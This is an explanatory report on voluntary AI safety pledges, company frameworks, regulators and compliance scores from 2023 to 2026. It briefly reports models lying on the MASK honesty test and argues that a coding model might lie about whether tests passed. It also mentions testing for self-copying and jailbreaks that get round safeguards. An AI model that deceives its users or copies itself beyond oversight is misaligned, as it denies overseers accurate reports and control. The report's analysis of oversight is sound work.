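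Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was more explicit about the limits in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). Responsible scaling policies are safety frameworks made up of voluntary commitments. Christiano thought that companies adopting them made effective regulation more likely, and wrote that he would have had serious reservations if he had thought they made it less likely. He did not consider them a substitute for regulation, because some developers would never adopt them and oversight would be too weak.

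Later events partly support them. Several companies were publishing safety frameworks voluntarily before California's SB 53 required it. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser and a critic of California's stricter SB 1047, wrote in 2025 that SB 53's drafters had shown respect for technical reality and some legislative restraint. Having working examples to copy makes a law like that easier to write.

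Voluntary rules can also gain force without a new statute. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes a code that companies may decline to sign, though those that decline may face closer scrutiny from regulators. It also notes that accounting standards and cybersecurity frameworks have often become mandatory in practice.

The three groups could reply that if a legislature copies industry practice, it also copies the gaps, such as letting each company write its own framework. A company's experiments are also unlikely to produce a rule that would seriously hurt the company, such as the proposed ban on cloud providers owning AI products.

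### Can the Federal Trade Commission punish a broken pledge?

A public promise may have some legal force. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices, and in January 2024 its staff warned AI companies that they must honour their privacy and confidentiality commitments to customers, wherever they made them.

The FTC has punished broken promises before, including at least one involving AI. Everalbum, a photo storage company, told users it would not apply facial recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on, and that it would delete their photos if they closed their accounts. The FTC alleged that neither statement was true for many users. A 2021 settlement required the company to delete the photos and the algorithms it had built with them. There seems to be no public record of the FTC bringing such a case against a frontier developer over a safety pledge.

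A deception case over a broken safety pledge would be difficult to bring. The FTC would have to show that the promise was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to their choices. A customer who picks a chatbot to help with spreadsheets may never have heard of its maker's promise to test it for biological weapons risks. Vague wording makes a breach harder to prove, and the company can say it was sincere at the time and later changed its policy.

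The penalty for a first offence is also weak. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for an ordinary first act of deception, and in 2021 the Supreme Court removed its main way to recover money for consumers in court. The FTC usually obtains an order, and can seek fines if the company violates it. Facebook settled charges over broken privacy promises in 2011 without paying a fine, then paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the resulting order. In the two-lab example, *F* would be close to zero for the first breach and possibly very large for the second.

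Stronger enforcement could also backfire. If the FTC punished companies for breaking safety promises but not for failing to make them, cautious lawyers would tell companies to promise less. A law requiring every large developer to make certain commitments would avoid this problem.

### Evidence from chemicals and nuclear power

Other industries have tried self-regulation after disasters, with very different results. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. American chemical companies responded with Responsible Care, a programme of safety and pollution codes that their trade association required its members to adopt. In its early years the programme had no outside verification or real penalties.

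King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), used federal data on toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 to compare members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with other chemical companies. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), tried to separate the programme's effect from differences between the companies that joined and those that didn't. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16%. One plausible explanation is that poor performers could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it required.

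Nuclear power is the strongest example for defenders of voluntary commitments. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its inspectors, who include staff from other companies' plants, regularly visit and grade each plant. INPO shares the grades at a meeting of the companies' chief executives, which embarrasses poor performers in front of their peers. A bad grade can also raise a plant's insurance costs.

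Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), credited INPO with large improvements in how utilities ran their plants, but found that INPO depended on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant's owner had not changed enough. INPO's pressure helped to force out the company's leadership only after the commission shut the plant down in 1987 because operators had been sleeping on duty.

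AI labs are only partly comparable to nuclear utilities. The utilities knew that one bad accident could turn the public against all of them, and AI labs may see a similar risk. But most utilities had their own territory and did not compete for customers, so they lost little by sharing safety lessons. AI labs compete for the same customers and staff, and they have no regulator with comparable power backing their pledges.

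### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The dispute now centres on the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (the owner of xAI) signed on 29 September 2026. The text, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quoted at length, has four points. Each company promises to:

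1. monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, including any unintended hacking
2. give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems
3. have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess the controls
4. set up an independent committee of its board to receive the resulting reports.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that it has no enforcement mechanism. When Trump listed agencies that could deal with AI misuse, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but left out the FTC. The agreement does say that it may make sense to turn its four steps into law over time, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.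 They also noted that the companies were already doing some of these things or had previously promised to.

The agreement's promise of an outside auditor is clearer than anything about audits in the 2023 pledges, but the agreement otherwise closely fits the three groups' description of self-regulation. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who then circulated a draft. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and administration officials helped shape the text, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Each company designs its own controls and hires its own auditor, who reports to the company's board. Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed in 2023, did not sign this time, although Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House lunch where the other companies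 agreed to it.

Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the agreement "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but said that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. In a Cato Institute statement headed "Voluntary, Unpublished AI Testing Framework Won't Reassure Anyone", however, he complained that the White House's separate voluntary plan for testing models overlooked what it was supposed to achieve.

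In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, written for the Brookings Institution, former Federal Communications Commission chairman Tom Wheeler (2026) objected that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Londoño sees largely the same feature as flexibility in a field where nobody yet knows the right rules. The Gujarat experiment and Responsible Care support Wheeler's view, at least while companies choose their auditors and face no penalty.

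Two more sets of promises followed. Nine governments and nine companies signed the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that several leading developers signed the Dumfries House Principles in early December, and that these ten principles grew out of a meeting with King Charles III and have unclear legal force.

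The Joint Commitment originally had no deadlines. A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work in October and told the labs to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December the White House published dates that the six companies had accepted. By 31 December each company must form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have its board committee carry out a first compliance review.

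These dates fill one of the gaps that Morar and Trivedi found in 2023. But they are still voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. LaCasse found no known consequence for missing a deadline. In January it should be easy to see whether each company has hired an auditor, but much harder to see what the auditor may examine or whether a bad report would delay a release.

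## Whether the companies kept their pledges

The first deadline under the 2026 Joint Commitment is a few weeks away, so evidence on whether companies keep such promises has to come from older ones. The 2023 White House pledges have the longest record, and Wang and colleagues have checked it in the most detail.

### Scores on the White House pledges

Wang and colleagues used their 30 yes-or-no indicators to score all 16 signatories, relying only on what each company had published about itself by 31 December 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company, and the whole team settled any disagreements. On average, companies earned 52% of the points. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%.

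| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking | 92% | 14 companies got full marks |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 described what their models could do |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Only two companies earned the point for empowering trust and safety teams |
| Information sharing | 50% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing with government |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every listed risk |
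| Help with society's large problems | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

The watermarking figure is inflated because it includes full marks for the many companies that made no sound or image models and so had nothing to watermark. The seven that did make such models averaged 84%, still higher than the figure for any other commitment.

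The figure for weight security probably understates the companies' compliance. A company has good reasons to keep its defences secret, and some signatories hardly develop models of their own, so the eleven zeros don't show that eleven companies left their weights unprotected. But secrecy can't fully explain the low figure, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to earn two of the three points.

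The study counted a company as failing a commitment if it had published nothing about it, although only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish information. The scoring was generous in other places. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

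The average also depends on how many indicators the researchers divided each promise into. Public reporting has seven and weight security has three, so public reporting counts for more than twice as much. Many of the judgements were also hard. The two scorers initially agreed on 76% of them, while two people guessing yes or no at random would agree on about half.

Apple's last place means little because it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The September 2023 signatories had signed at least 15 months before it and still averaged 42.5%, compared with 69% for the July 2023 group. Wang and colleagues suspect that the pledges suited the first group's businesses better.

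A bigger limitation is that nobody knows what the companies would have done without the pledges. A company that wants customers will describe its models' abilities anyway. The 52% is roughly the share of promised conduct that companies had publicly documented, and the share they carried out could be higher or lower.

Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, a news report published a year after the first pledges, describes similar results. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, thought most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. For example, Google, Microsoft and Meta rewarded outsiders for reporting some flaws, but not jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Microsoft and Meta also didn't seem to test whether their models could copy themselves, a danger named in the pledges. Meta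 replied that it tested for autonomous hacking abilities, which could be a precursor to self-copying. Grant Fergusson of EPIC said the companies had put together "the trappings" of responsible development without much follow-through.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies made a stronger promise at a summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) sets out the terms. Each company would publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025 and set thresholds beyond which it considered a risk intolerable. If it could not keep a model's risks below those thresholds, it would "not develop or deploy" the model at all. The 2023 pledges were less explicit about what a company should do after a bad test result. Four more companies signed later, making 20.

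The promise to publish had a visible effect. METR, a research non-profit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, found three detailed frameworks to compare for its 2024 *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. By March 2025, METR had nine more (METR, 2025), so the number had quadrupled in less than a year.

METR still counted only twelve companies with frontier safety policies in December 2025. Of the other eight signatories, IBM had only summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The remaining six (01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) had published no framework. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026)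 counts all eight as having broken their promise, including all three Chinese signatories.

Even fewer companies met the original deadline in full. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, tracked the first 16 signatories. After the deadline, its tracker listed six companies as fully compliant, four as partly compliant and six as falling short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency.

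Some of the published frameworks also left out part of what the companies had promised at Seoul. METR's December comparison lists nine frameworks with conditions for halting a release and eight with conditions for halting development. By this count, only six of the 20 signatories had written down both parts of the promise not to "develop or deploy": Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere's framework had neither.

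The frameworks are often too vague for outsiders to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the twelve documents on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34%, Cohere's lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Many frameworks say that a company "may consider" a serious step such as a pause, which is a commitment the company can hardly break.

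These are demanding criteria for a young field, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural. They also scored what companies wrote, which may differ from what the companies do. But a company that adopted the best practices already found across the twelve frameworks would have scored 54%. Much of the shortfall therefore isn't due to a lack of known methods.

### Disputed readings

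Most of the specific allegations against companies come from the Midas Project, a watchdog. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the project's main cases. These cases show several ways a framework can fail, but not how often companies comply, because a watchdog looks for failures.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it rated "High" for cybersecurity ability. OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, requires a model rated High to have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" before release. Gallagher argues that the rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In its safety report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

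OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler found no ambiguity in the text. OpenAI also said it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy, so under its reading the safeguards might never be triggered.

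On 12 February, Google updated Deep Think, Gemini 3's mode for hard reasoning problems. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance", and this update seems to qualify.

When the Midas Project asked about published risk evaluations, Google said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. It later added that its further safety evaluations had confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along.

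If Google ran the extra tests in time, it may well have kept its promise to evaluate. But the only evidence outsiders had of this was Google's own statement, and its first answer had referred them to tests of an older model.

Both releases came after California's SB 53 took effect, so in principle a wrong reading could now be illegal. But Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear, and a dispute over ambiguous wording would be a difficult test case.

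### A crossed threshold

xAI published a full framework in August 2025, six months late. Its February draft had consisted largely of placeholders. Gallagher reports that the new version barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will state things it has reason to believe are false.

One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company said it had designed the model for coding, so the threshold did not apply. Gallagher replies that lying is arguably more dangerous in a coding model, because these models often act with little supervision. For example, a programmer who asks whether the tests passed needs a true answer.

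This was close to the bright-line rule that the three groups wanted, since anyone could compare 71.9 with 50. But the company still decided which models the rule covered. Its framework, which METR quotes, left room for this by describing thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize". A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, satisfied the rule with a score of 49%, though the limit is not strict if it allows a model to lie in nearly half of its test answers.

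### A rewritten promise

Anthropic published the earliest of the safety frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy included a pause commitment, which Anthropic openly dropped in version 3.0 in February 2026.

Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, said one reason for changing it was that it put "an enormous amount of pressure" on Anthropic to declare that its models lacked the relevant abilities, since finding them could mean a commercially devastating slowdown. He did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements as a result. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave Time magazine another reason, which was that the company couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead".

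Karnofsky's argument deserves some weight, because a strict rule that tempts a company to misjudge its own tests could be worse than a looser rule that it applies honestly. But the argument also supports having someone else judge the tests, which would remove the temptation and keep the rule. Kaplan's reason, the incentive in the two-lab example, is harder for one company to address alone.

Zhang and colleagues report that METR's policy director called the change more evidence that society was unprepared for catastrophic AI risks. The director also worried about a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises gradually without crossing a threshold that forces a decision.

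Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published the Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the new law. Gallagher calls it significantly thinner than the scaling policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached to them. The framework was legally binding but left Anthropic more discretion than the more detailed scaling policy, which had no legal force.

Cautious lawyers would probably advise this once a broken promise can lead to a fine. An auditor could therefore find Anthropic fully compliant with the legal document while learning little about whether it had followed its stronger voluntary policy. SB 53's penalties for breaking a framework also would not deter a company from replacing it with a weaker one.

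### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) shows that Anthropic was not alone. For the July edition, the institute collected public documents and survey answers on nine companies up to 3 June. Seven outside experts graded each company in six areas, using 37 indicators and their own weights, and the institute averaged the results. Anthropic got the top grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta got a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

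The institute campaigns for regulation and has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the grading approach penalises companies that release their models' weights, because their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. The grades also cover matters such as military work, even if a company made no promises about them, so Anthropic's C+ does not measure how many promises it kept.

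The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Some now made a pause depend on what competitors did. This finding depends less on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can compare the old policies with the new ones.

Conditional pledges like these depend on somebody verifying that rivals comply, and nobody does so yet. Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. The institute found that all three wanted other leading companies to stop at the same time under verifiable terms. None had defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

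### Practices that spread

Some evidence also favours the companies. No developer had a published safety framework when the White House announced its pledges in July 2023. By late 2025 at least twelve did, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that companies had announced more than half of them that year. These frameworks gave critics written standards to hold companies to. For example, a score of 71.9% broke a rule only because xAI had published a limit of 50%.

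Outside testing spread too, though slowly. At Britain's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of the four had not given the British government's testers pre-release access by late April 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed agreements giving the US government's AI Safety Institute direct access to their models.

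Anthropic made its promises easier to check by publishing a web page that lists each of its voluntary commitments beside the actions it has taken. Wang and colleagues praise the page and think every large developer could do the same. The six highest scorers in their study were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded in the same month as the White House pledges, whose members agreed to share information about risks. Membership may not have caused the higher scores, since careful companies may be more likely to join.

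### Costly restraint

An if-then commitment seems to have worked as intended in May 2025. Anthropic was preparing to launch Claude Opus 4 and could not clearly rule out that the model had reached one of the company's danger thresholds. As Zhang and colleagues describe, Anthropic turned on stronger protections as a precaution, guarding the model's weights more closely and making the model harder to jailbreak. The company chose the less convenient option when in doubt, despite the pressure that Karnofsky later described. But the safeguards were ready, so it could keep its promise and still launch the model.

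Holding back a product costs a company more in lost sales. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that could find unknown software flaws and write working attacks without human guidance. Mythos found thousands of flaws across virtually every major operating system and browser, and a run could cost less than $50. Anthropic waited until June to release Fable 5, a successor with more safeguards, to the public. A company that cared only about sales could have sold access to Mythos sooner and more widely.

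Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos shows that a company can hold back a product despite competition. It is weaker evidence that companies will keep commitments to pause development, because Anthropic went on to develop a successor.
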